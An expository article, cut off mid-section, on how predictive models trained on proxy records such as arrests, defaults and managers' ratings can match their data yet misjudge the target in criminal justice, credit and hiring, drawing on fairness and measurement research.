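# When a predictive model fits its records but not the world: evidence from criminal justice, credit and hiring

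## How a model can match its records and misdescribe the world

A predictive model can match its records almost perfectly and still be wrong about what its users want to know, because the records usually hold something else. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but its files record arrests. A bank wants to know who is able to repay, but its files record missed payments on the loans it chose to make. An employer wants to know who will work well, but its files record managers' ratings. A model trained on such files learns to predict arrests, missed payments and ratings. The usual accuracy test compares its predictions with more records of the same kind, so a high score doesn't prove that the model predicts crime, ability to repay or quality of work well.

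Such models are widely used. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment instruments, which score a person's estimated chance of reoffending or missing court. The lending company Upstart uses machine learning to predict whether applicants can repay, and employers screen candidates through platforms such as Pymetrics. Developers judge most of these systems by predictive accuracy, but some accurate systems improve nobody's outcomes. There are several possible reasons, including that a judge may ignore the score or that the record may not match the target. A mismatch between record and target is among the hardest to notice because the record itself contains no sign of it.

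### What the usual checks compare

X stands for the features, which are what the developer knows about a person at the time of the prediction, such as age, prior arrests or income. Y is the recorded outcome, or label. Y* is the target, the quantity the users care about. When Y* is unobserved and Y stands in for it, Y is called a proxy. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives typical examples: re-arrest as a proxy for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

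Training means adjusting a model until its predictions from X come close to Y. A flexible model can do this by memorising the records, so developers hold some back. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers fit the model on one part of the data, choose between versions on a second part, and use a third part, the test set, only at the end. They then compute a few figures on the test set. Accuracy is the share of people whose outcome the model predicted correctly. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the records. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of arrest have an arrest in the records. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect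 ordering.

In those definitions, "correctly" means in agreement with Y, the frequencies are frequencies of Y, and a case "with the outcome" is a case where Y = 1. None of the definitions uses Y*. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, under which a model is 100% accurate if and only if its outputs match every label in the test data.

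Developers can't test a model against Y* because no file contains it. Guerdan and colleagues instead recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", which comes from earlier work on child welfare screening. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy, then ask what they would still worry about.

### Two districts with the same records

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two districts, A and B, and 200 in each reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in A and a quarter of those in B. To keep the example simple, they never arrest an innocent person. The records then show 100 arrests in A and 50 in B.

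A developer trains a model on these records with the district as its only feature. The model predicts a 10% chance of arrest in A and 5% in B. The next year, courts release another 1,000 people in each district and nothing else changes. Apart from random variation, the new records again show 100 arrests in A and 50 in B, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC on arrests is about 0.59, which is modest, but no model could do better with that one feature.

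People in A and B are equally dangerous, but a judge who reads those predictions as the risk of crime will conclude that people in A are twice as dangerous as people in B. The model's AUC for actual reoffending is exactly 0.5, so it ranks people no better than chance. Even the oracle, which would name all 150 people whom police will arrest, would miss 250 of the 400 who reoffend.

The same records would also result if police detected half of the offenders in both districts, and 200 people reoffended in A but only 100 in B.

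| World | District | People who reoffend | Share detected | Arrests on record | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal detection | A | 200 | one half | 100 | 10% |
| Unequal detection | B | 200 | one quarter | 50 | 5% |
| Unequal offending | A | 200 | one half | 100 | 10% |
| Unequal offending | B | 100 | one half | 50 | 5% |

Because the arrest counts are the same, the model is the same and gets the same test results. But in the world of unequal offending, it correctly rates A as twice as risky as B, although both of its figures are half the true reoffending rates.

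No quantity of arrest data separates the two worlds. A million more records would pin down the 10% and the 5% to further decimal places, and both worlds imply exactly those numbers. The general form is short:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) × d(X)

The arrest rate among people with features X equals their reoffending rate multiplied by d, the rate at which police detect reoffending. The data determine this product but not either factor. Any detection rate between the arrest rate and 1 gives a possible reoffending rate, so reoffending could be anywhere from 10% to 100% in district A and from 5% to 100% in district B. District A could be twenty times as risky as B, or a tenth as risky.

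Statisticians say that the reoffending rate is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind, together with the stated assumptions, would not determine it. Wrongful arrests add another unknown rate. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) works through similar algebra for people's reports of harm, with one rate for true reports and another for false ones, neither of which can be read directly off the reports. Collecting more features about each person does not help, since detection may depend on those too, and a theorem on extra variables shows that adding them can even make matters worse.

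Getting further requires another assumption or a different kind of data. If we assume that detection is equal everywhere, A is twice as risky. Anyone who reads an arrest score as a comparison of criminal risk makes that assumption, usually without stating it. The assumption can be badly wrong. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that half of the simple assaults known to police in Nashville led to an arrest, compared with a quarter in Memphis.

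The same obstacle also arises outside criminal justice. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees. Few reports from a neighbourhood may mean that few trees have fallen or that few residents report them. Researchers call the difficulty of separating these explanations the benchmark problem. Liu and colleagues prove that it cannot be solved from the data without repeat reports about the same incident. The first report establishes that a tree is down, and the rate of later reports about that tree shows how readily people there report, provided that reports arrive at random at a steady rate. Using this method, they found that residents report about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Arrest files offer no obvious equivalent, because an offence that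 police miss does not remain in place for another officer to record.

Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, prove that in a standard family of epidemic models, the shape of an epidemic over time does not reveal how many infections go uncounted. Even a constant level of under-reporting can go undetected. Finding the true number requires other data, such as antibody tests on blood donors or a large random sample of the population.

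### Mismeasured, missing and altered outcomes

Unequal detection is an example of **label bias**, which is systematic error in the recorded outcome as a measure of the target. Credit records can have the same problem. Suppose a bank records a default once a borrower falls ninety days behind. Some borrowers who could have paid will be recorded as defaulting because they withheld the money in a dispute, while others will have spotless records only because they borrowed from relatives. In hiring, the label is often somebody's opinion. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting many more pictures of women. Her colleague finds that his model rarely rates women as suitable job candidates, but collecting more data on women doesn't help him. His labels are human ratings of candidates, and more ratings from the same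 raters have the same bias. Barocas and Selbst (2014) warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that a model whose labels are past hiring decisions can likewise inherit the prejudices of the people who made them.

When comparing groups, the amount of error matters less than whether it varies between them. In the world of unequal offending, police missed half of all offenders, but the ranking was still correct. The ranking was wrong in the other world because police detected offenders at different rates in different districts.

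**Selective labels** are outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released the defendant. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants with identical files. A loan officer interviews all of them and lends to the 500 who seem steady to her, and 25 of these (5%) default. If she had lent to the other 500, 125 of them (25%) would have defaulted. The true default rate for people with that file is therefore 15%, but the bank's records show 5%, and so will a held-out test on more of her loans. If the bank replaces her with a model trained on these records and lends to everyone with that file, the default rate will triple. The records are accurate, but they leave out the outcomes of the half she rejected, and she chose that half using impressions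 that are not in the files.

The remaining gap occurs when **the decision itself changed the outcome**, which Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. Tal retells the standard example, which is medical. In 1995 the computer scientist Rich Caruana was part of a team that built models to help decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. Another algorithm, which produces readable rules, learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. A hospital that followed this rule would have given asthmatics low priority for admission. Physicians said the likely cause was that they took asthmatics with pneumonia so seriously that they often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved them. The deaths were recorded correctly, but the physicians wanted to know who would be in danger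 if everyone received the same care, and the patients in the records had received very different care.

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that gets recorded. If judges place certain defendants under close supervision and the supervision works, the records will make such defendants look safe to release without it. In lending, the error can run the other way. If a bank charges doubtful borrowers more interest and the higher payments push some of them into default, its records will overstate how risky they were at a normal rate. If an employer gives the best mentors to the recruits it expects most from, the mentoring will help confirm those expectations.

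A single tool can have all of these problems at once. A pretrial tool, for example, is typically trained on arrests among people whom judges released, some of them under supervision that changed their behavior.

### Overfitting and changing populations

These gaps are easy to confuse with two better-known problems. One is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training records that do not recur. Developers notice it when the model does well on the training data but badly on held-out data, and more data or a simpler model usually helps. The model in the two-district example does not overfit, because it contains only two numbers and both are accurate about arrests.

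Populations also differ between places and change over time. Suresh and Guttag note that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. A developer who collects fresh records in the new place will see that the predictions match them less well. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues classify this as a problem of reliability, the stability of a measure across occasions and conditions. They distinguish it from validity, which is whether the tool predicts the quantity people think it predicts.

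The separation is worth keeping because new records can also mislead. If, in the example of unequal detection, police in B start to detect half of the offenders, arrests there will rise from 50 to 100. Anyone monitoring the model will see it fail in B and may well report that the population has become more dangerous, though offending has not changed. Retrained on the new records, the model will predict 10% for both districts and correctly treat them as equal for the first time, but the developer could not tell from the arrests that this was correct.

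### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before courts used software to score defendants. They usually validated a test by correlating its scores with some criterion, such as teachers' judgments of their pupils. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to validate a test when nobody accepts any criterion as fully adequate. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its intended concept.

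In their main example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A researcher who claims only that the test predicts sweating needs to report just that coefficient and how the study was run. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and there are others, for instance that it measures academic ambition. To choose between them, the researcher needs other kinds of evidence, such as whether high scorers also seem tense to the people who live with them, and whether scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, as they should be if ambition has nothing to do with them. A held-out test of a risk score is like the sweat correlation, since it can show that the score predicts arrest. The claim that the score measures danger to the public is an interpretation, like the claim about anxiety,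 and needs the same sort of support.

Cronbach and Meehl also noticed that a new measure can turn out better than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch, but nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. So when a model's prediction differs from a label, the prediction is not necessarily wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into the debate about algorithms. They ask seven things of a measure:

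- Does it look plausible?
- Does it cover the whole concept?
- Does it agree with other sound measures of the concept?
- Does it avoid tracking different concepts?
- Does it predict relevant things that its designers did not build into it?
- Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe about the concept?
- What follows from using it?

The answer to each of these questions is a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach apply the list to COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument whose documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and omits crimes that don't lead to an arrest, so it does not cover the concept of recidivism. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other instruments, but Jacobs and Wallach warn against being reassured by this if the other instruments also rely on arrests. They also distinguish the fifth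 question from out-of-sample prediction, the usual test in computer science, because answering it requires evidence from outside the measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) has since applied the list to language models that grade other systems' output.

Coston and colleagues argue that evaluators should ask whether a score is valid before asking whether it is fair. An evaluator who does not know what a score measures will struggle to tell whether it treats two groups alike.

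### Whether a true target exists

This argument assumes that something exists beyond what the record captures, which not everyone accepts. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, held that one can validate a test objectively only against a specific criterion, and that claiming it measures anything more is "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl replied that inference from a whole pattern of correlations is ordinary induction and should not be called speculation.

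The sceptic's case is strongest for words like "merit". *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) discusses an employer who wants good sales staff. Being personable matters in that job but is hard to define and harder to measure, so the employer may instead define a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales. It is not obvious that there is any further fact about who is a good employee for the model to get wrong. The meaning of "creditworthiness" is also open to dispute. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* describes a creditworthy consumer as one "likely to repay their debts", which is very close to what default records measure. Yet Kiviat (2019) notes that lending on whatever variables predicted past default is only one way to lend, though the dominant one in the United States. A lender with other aims could reasonably mean something else by the word.

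A sceptic may argue that a model that predicts arrest should simply be described as predicting arrest, which would leave no gap between the description and the records. The description of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial instrument, changed in roughly this way. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) presented nine factors that best predict whether a defendant will "commit new criminal activity" (NCA), and Utah's courts still used that phrase in *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), NCA stands for "new criminal arrest". The organisation's current description, *About the Public Safety Assessment*, also refers only to arrests.

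But people act on the score as if it measured the target, whatever it is called. The same current description lists community safety among the main interests of the pretrial phase, and safety depends on crimes, whether or not police solve them. The new wording also did not reach everyone. Joy (2023), in *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment*, written for Vermont, describes the score as the risk of "engaging in new criminal activity" and explains how it helps to set a defendant's release conditions. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, from New Mexico, uses the same phrase. An accurate name is still useful because it helps a careful judge understand what the number is, but it does not justify holding more people from district A than from district B.

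Whether there is a fact for the records to get wrong probably depends on the target. Whether someone committed a burglary is a fact even if nobody ever finds out, so a model of arrests can be wrong about it. "Merit" has no such fact behind it until someone defines it. Once an employer does, for example as sales adjusted for how rich the territory is, managers' ratings can be wrong about merit in that sense. Jacobs and Wallach ask for such explicit definitions where a concept is contested. For labels that come from human judgment, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a partial test in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. It assesses whether disagreements among annotators look like errors around one shared truth or like several individual truths. They tried it on a language task, so using it for job ratings would be an extrapolation. The test also can't distinguish raters who all share a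 prejudice from raters who agree on the truth.

Sometimes the recorded outcome is the one the user cares about. A lender concerned only with its own losses can use default as the target, though it still will not know whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. Courts want defendants to appear, but under the 2020 definition from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Whether a missed hearing enters the data therefore depends partly on how strict the judge is.

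## Proofs that a better fit to the record can be a worse fit to the target

Mathematical results distinguish recording errors that barely harm a model, even when they are common, from those that make the model worse at predicting the target as it gets better at predicting the record.

### Errors that keep the ranking

Suppose police arrest a fixed share a of the people who do not reoffend, and miss a fixed share b of those who do. A person with features x can then get an arrest record in two ways. Police may catch her reoffending, which has probability (1 − b) × P(Y* = 1 | x), or arrest her although she did nothing, which has probability a × (1 − P(Y* = 1 | x)). The two add up to

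P(Y = 1 | x) = a + (1 − a − b) × P(Y* = 1 | x)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this from a general formula in which a and b can differ from person to person. In the two-district example, a was zero and 1 − b was the detection rate.

If police arrest 2% of people who don't reoffend (a) and miss 50% of those who do (b), someone with a 10% chance of reoffending has a 6.8% chance of arrest, and someone with a 40% chance of reoffending has a 21.2% chance of arrest. Both figures are too low as estimates of reoffending, and the second person looks about three times as risky as the first instead of four times. But the ranking is still correct, for these two people and for every other pair, because the chance of arrest rises in a straight line with the chance of reoffending as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals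 1, arrests carry no information about reoffending, and above 1 the ranking is reversed. In real arrest data, a + b is probably well below 1. Even if police miss 95% of people who reoffend, the ranking stays correct as long as they arrest fewer than 5% of those who don't.

A correct ranking does not help much in setting a cut-off, though. A judge who wants to detain everyone with more than a 30% chance of reoffending would have to detain everyone with more than a 16.4% chance of arrest, and she can calculate that threshold only if she knows a and b.

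### Errors that depend on the person

The ranking is preserved only because everyone shares the same line. If a or b varies with x, people with different features have different lines. Suppose one man has a 30% chance of reoffending and lives where police catch a quarter of offenders, while another has a 20% chance and lives where they catch half. Their chances of arrest are 7.5% and 10%, so a perfect model of arrests ranks them in the wrong order for reoffending.

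This can happen even without neighbourhoods. In an example from Menon and colleagues, the chance that a label is wrong is half the true probability of the outcome. A person with a true probability of 75% then has a recorded probability of 56%, but a person with a true probability of 95% has a recorded probability of 52%.

The same paper contains two reassuring theorems. The first assumes that, for any given x, errors are equally likely in both directions and have a probability below 50%. Anyone whose true probability is above 50% then has a recorded probability above 50%, so yes-or-no predictions are right at that cut-off, but this is not guaranteed at any other. Arrest records do not fit this assumption, because police miss many offenders and arrest comparatively few innocent people. If police catch half of offenders, someone with an 80% chance of reoffending has a 40% chance of arrest.

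The second theorem shows that the ranking is preserved if errors are most common in the truly uncertain cases and the difference between the two error rates meets a technical condition. People labelling images plausibly make errors in this way. Menon and colleagues tested the result on handwritten sixes and sevens. They removed the most ambiguous digits, then flipped about 30% of the training labels, mostly for digits that were hard to tell apart. Two models trained on these labels still classified 94% and 96% of new digits correctly. So a record can be wrong in three cases out of ten and do little harm, while the two-district record gives a misleading comparison even though it contains no false arrests. The cases differ because people misread digits that are hard to read, whereas police miss offences partly because of where they patrol, which is not the same as how likely the offender was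 to commit the offence.

### When an extra feature does harm

Developers often assume that more features are better, because a useful feature should improve the predictions and a useless one should get a weight near zero. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this assumption can fail when the label is a proxy. It can fail even with unlimited data, so overfitting is not the cause.

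They compare two models trained on the record Y. A simple model uses some features X, and a complex model uses X and an additional feature Z. Each is the best possible predictor of the record from its own features. That is, the simple model gives each person the average of Y among people with the same X, and the complex model gives the average among people with the same X and Z. The theorem states exactly how far apart their mean squared errors on the target Y* are:

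error of complex − error of simple = (E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]) − 2 × E[Cov(complex prediction, Y* | X)]

E is an average over people, Var is variance and Cov is covariance. The bracket is the amount by which Z improves the fit to the record. It is never negative, and it counts against the complex model. Only the covariance can offset it, and only if, among people with the same X, those whom the complex model rates higher have the target outcome more often. If they don't, the complex model is worse on the target by at least as much as it is better on the record.

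The proof starts with a group of people who have identical X. The simple model predicts the group's average Y for everyone. The complex model shifts each person's prediction by an amount m, up for some and down for others. These shifts average to zero because the group's average prediction has to stay the same. The complex model's average squared error against Y* therefore equals the simple model's, plus the average of m², minus twice the average of m × Y*. The m² term equals the improvement in the fit to the record, and the m × Y* term is the covariance term. Averaging over all the groups gives the theorem.

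The algebra also yields the rule of thumb that Z is worth including only if the target moves, on average, more than half a point in the same direction for each point that Z moves the prediction. If the label were the target itself, the target would move one full point on average.

The two districts make a small test case. Without any features, a model gives everyone a 7.5% chance of arrest. With the district as a feature, it gives 10% in A and 5% in B. These are the mean squared errors:

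| Model | Error on arrests | Error on reoffending, if detection is unequal | Error on reoffending, if offending is unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without district | 0.069375 | 0.175625 | 0.133125 |
| With district | 0.068750 | 0.176250 | 0.131250 |

Adding the district reduces the error on arrests by 0.000625. If detection is unequal, it increases the error on reoffending by exactly the same amount. If offending is unequal, it reduces that error by three times as much. The differences are small because the district is a weak predictor. A developer sees only the arrests column, which is identical in both cases and shows a lower error when the district is included.

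Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a simpler test for a single feature, Z, that enters the complex model linearly. Suppose that, among people with the same X, higher values of Z go with more arrests. If higher values of Z go with less reoffending, or are uncorrelated with it, then leaving Z out reduces the error on the target. The same holds with the signs reversed. A developer can calculate the correlation with arrests from the files but has to assume the sign of the correlation with reoffending.

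Random noise in the record does not cause this problem. In the preprint of the paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider a record that equals the target plus noise unrelated to any of the features. A manager's rating would be like this if it reflected the quality of a person's work plus the manager's mood that day. The average rating of people with given features then differs from the average quality of their work only by a constant that is the same for both models, so the model with more information does at least as well on the target. Fixed error rates do not cause the problem either if a + b is below 1, because the formula at the start of this section then implies that each point of difference in predicted arrest rates reflects at least a point of difference in reoffending.

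### Equal arrest records, unequal policing

The paper's main example of a feature to leave out is the neighbourhood. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but police catch half of all offences where the first person lives and a quarter where the second lives. Two arrests correspond to about four offences in the first area and about eight in the second, so the person from the more heavily policed area has probably offended less. If the neighbourhood itself has little influence on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future.

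Police are still more likely to rearrest the person from the heavily policed area. Some of the difference in offending will fade, because past conduct only partly predicts future conduct, but the difference in policing will remain. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore raise this person's score, which is correct for predicting arrests but wrong for predicting crime.

The number of past arrests has two causes, offending and policing, and statisticians call such a variable a collider. The two causes may be unrelated across the whole population, but among people with the same number of arrests, those who offended more tend to have been policed less.

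Zanger-Tishler and colleagues build a small mathematical model of this situation, with all quantities on the same standardised scale. They set three strengths to 0.4: the effect of policing on arrests, the effect of offending on arrests, and the persistence of individual offending from one period to the next. Then they vary the correlation between a neighbourhood's level of policing and its residents' offending. Knowing the neighbourhood always improves the prediction of arrests. With these settings, by their formulas, it worsens the prediction of offending when the correlation is below about 0.38, so it can do so even when the neighbourhood is a moderately good guide to offending.

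Heavily policed areas may also have more crime, which is often why police are there. Whether a real tool should include neighbourhood depends on how strongly policing and crime are linked among people with the same arrest record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite evidence that policing distorts some records, including a study of drug arrests in Seattle, but this evidence does not establish how much offending differs between areas.

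### Felony arrests and hospital patients

To see whether the effect appears with realistic data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained a simple model and a complex model on actual rearrests, using 25,918 cases of people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests, as many existing risk tools do. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

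The researchers used real ages, arrest histories, locations and rearrests, but they simulated reoffending because nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes. They gave each person a probability of reoffending that fell with age, rose with past arrests and, if the arrest was in a high-policing district, also depended on an adjustable parameter, ρ. Under their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if arrested in an ordinary district. In a high-policing district, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

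They then measured how well each model ranked people by simulated reoffending. The simple model had the higher AUC when ρ was negative, and the complex model had the higher AUC when ρ was sufficiently positive. This usefully extends the theorem, which concerns squared error, because courts often care more about ranking. The simulation provides no evidence about crime in that county, since the researchers chose ρ. The district is better left out of the model if people from heavily policed districts are thought to offend less than others with the same age and record, and better included if they are thought to offend much more.

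Their second test used data that already contained a target. The data covered patients whom hospitals might enrol in a programme of extra care, and came from the researchers who had found that a commercial tool trained on medical spending underrated the needs of Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict the next year's spending. The complex model had 150 predictors, covering current health, demographics and past spending, while the simple one had only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which model better identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

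At every programme size tested, the simple model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. This is probably because past spending helps predict future spending partly by identifying people who use a lot of care, and among equally ill people, those who use a lot of care are disproportionately white.

This is stronger evidence than the felony test, because nobody chose the relationship between spending and illness to suit the argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, to protect patients' privacy, the released file contains synthetic patients whose characteristics follow approximately the same patterns as the real ones. Second, a count of chronic diseases is itself a record, and it may miss undiagnosed diseases in people who rarely see a doctor, although it is clearly closer to medical need than spending is.

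### Text that reveals gender

In these two tests, the researchers could remove a column from a table, but an application essay has no columns to remove. Developers usually turn the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from it, and none of the numbers has a clear meaning. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies what happens when the labels are biased and the features are embeddings.

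They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the target and created a biased record by adding a random amount to every man's score and subtracting a random amount from every woman's. They varied the average size of these adjustments from 0 to 2.5 points. At the largest setting, men's scores rose by five points relative to women's, on average.

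Isley and colleagues left out gender and other explicit demographic features, but a model trained to predict gender from the embeddings still had an AUC of 99.6%. They then removed names from the applications and replaced words such as "he" with "they". The AUC fell to 81.2%, still far better than guessing.

They prove that this matters in direct proportion. Imagine two versions of the same application that differ only in signals of gender, such as the name, the pronouns and a mention of a sorority. If the bias in the labels depends only on gender, then

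score gap between versions = gap with unbiased labels + 2 × average bonus × shift in the estimated probability that the applicant is male

In their data, switching from the female to the male version shifted that probability by 91.2 percentage points. With unbiased labels, the model scored the female versions 0.67 points higher. With a bonus of 2.5 points, the formula predicts that an applicant will score about 3.9 points higher as a man, and the measured gaps matched the predictions almost perfectly. If a programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women would fall to almost zero. The average original score of those admitted would also fall, because less qualified men would replace more qualified women.

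Experiments on other data support this. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that injected label bias does more damage when the features reveal group membership, and that removing such features can reduce the damage. But in two datasets where the features predicted group membership poorly, one of them COMPAS data, even the maximum amount of label bias made no significant difference to the fairness measure.

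Isley and colleagues' remedy starts from what admissions officers say they look for. They worked with the programme's staff to draw up a rubric of 396 items: 14 on the essays, 8 on work history, 39 on letters of recommendation and 335 on academic record, including grades in particular courses. Language models then scored every application on each item, and the researchers trained a model on those scores, which they call rubric embeddings.

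The rubric model fitted the biased scores worse than a model trained on the ordinary embeddings or one trained on both sets of features, but it fitted the original scores better than either. A developer with only the biased scores would have ranked the best model last and discarded it. The rubric model also showed almost no gap between male and female versions of an application, and it selected the strongest classes at every level of bias.

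The theorem on extra features explains this result. If officers base their scores almost entirely on what the rubric covers, the rest of the text adds little information about the original score once the rubric items are known. It can still help predict the biased score, because it reveals gender. The fit to the original score then worsens by nearly as much as the fit to the biased score improves.

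However, the experiment favoured the rubric. Staff from the programme whose officers produced the original scores helped to write the rubric, which made it more likely to reproduce those scores. Reproducing them does not show that the rubric identifies the people who will do best as students. The injected bias was also simple. Isley and colleagues point out that a rubric gives less protection if biased labels change the weight of a legitimate item. For example, if women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight.

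### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known failure of a hiring model may not have had the cause people usually give. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes how a team at Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed".

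Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but they might still have discriminated in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's account relies on five anonymous sources, who also told him that the tool often recommended unqualified candidates and that its results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

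The usual explanation is label bias, meaning that Amazon had favoured men in the past and the model learned to do the same. Isley and colleagues suggest that omitted variables could have produced the same behaviour even with fair labels. Suppose that experience with a certain kind of software matters for a job, that male applicants have more of it on average, and that the model's features do not capture it. The word "women's" then helps to predict performance because it partly stands in for the missing information. As a result, the model will mark down a woman with plenty of that experience along with women who have none.

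They found a similar effect in the opposite direction in their own study. With unbiased labels, the embedding model scored the female versions of applications 0.67 points higher, but the gap almost disappeared when they added features that the embeddings had captured poorly. They infer that the model had been using gender as a proxy for those features. This also explains why one popular correction worked badly. It averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, which closes the gap but in this case also removed credit that women had earned for qualities the embeddings did not capture.

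Nobody outside Amazon can tell which explanation is right in its case, because Dastin does not describe exactly what outcome the programs learned to predict and Amazon has not published the data. The answer matters because the developers should have added more features if the existing ones left out something relevant to the job, but doing so could have made the ratings worse if the labels were biased.

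### What follows from an assumed error

All of these results assume that the record contains a certain kind of error and show what then happens to the model. The proofs leave no doubt about that consequence, but none of the results shows that a real record contains the error. Isley and colleagues know the size of the male advantage in their labels because they put it there, whereas a company with ten years of hiring decisions doesn't know the size of any such advantage in its records.

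A fairness test cannot detect bias in a model's training labels if it relies on the same labels. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) discusses a company that trains a candidate filter on performance reviews and then uses the same reviews to check that the filter treats groups equally. If the reviews are biased against some groups, the filter can pass the test and still be unfair.

Researchers can vary the assumed error in their records and see how much it takes to change their conclusion. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for risk assessment tools, using two sets of criminal justice data. They found that even small errors in arrest records could call into question findings about racial bias in predictions of reoffending. A finding that holds only if arrest records are almost perfectly accurate is weak, whatever the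 true error rate.

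## Simulations of systems that shape their own test data

Once an organisation uses a model, the predictions influence which outcomes are recorded, and those records later serve as the model's test data. Suppose a police department trains a model on past offences and sends extra patrols to the areas with the highest predictions. Officers see and record more offences there, partly because more of them are looking, so the next month's records show many offences in the areas the model picked. The predictions look accurate when checked against those records. The department then retrains the model on the new records, which raises the predictions for the same areas, and sends more patrols there.

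Police can greatly change arrest records without any algorithm. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites figures from New York, where police made 1,851 arrests for public marijuana possession in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after a change in enforcement strategy. If enforcement had stayed the same, public possession would have had to grow about twentyfold in nine years to produce that rise.

### Drug policing in Oakland

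The best-known simulation of this loop is in Lum and Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime without police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population of Oakland, a set of imaginary residents who match the real city's demographics. They used this to estimate how many drug users live in each small square of the city.

By this estimate, rates of drug use were fairly even across Oakland, but the police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on police records of drug crimes. The algorithm gives each square a background crime rate and adds a temporary boost after each recorded crime, much as seismologists model aftershocks. For every day of 2011, it flagged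 the squares with the highest predicted rates.

The algorithm mostly flagged squares in areas already over-represented in the police records. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

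That result comes from label bias alone, since the algorithm's choices had not yet affected the records. To simulate the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in each flagged square by 20% and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. Its predictions for the flagged squares then increasingly exceeded those for the rest of the city.

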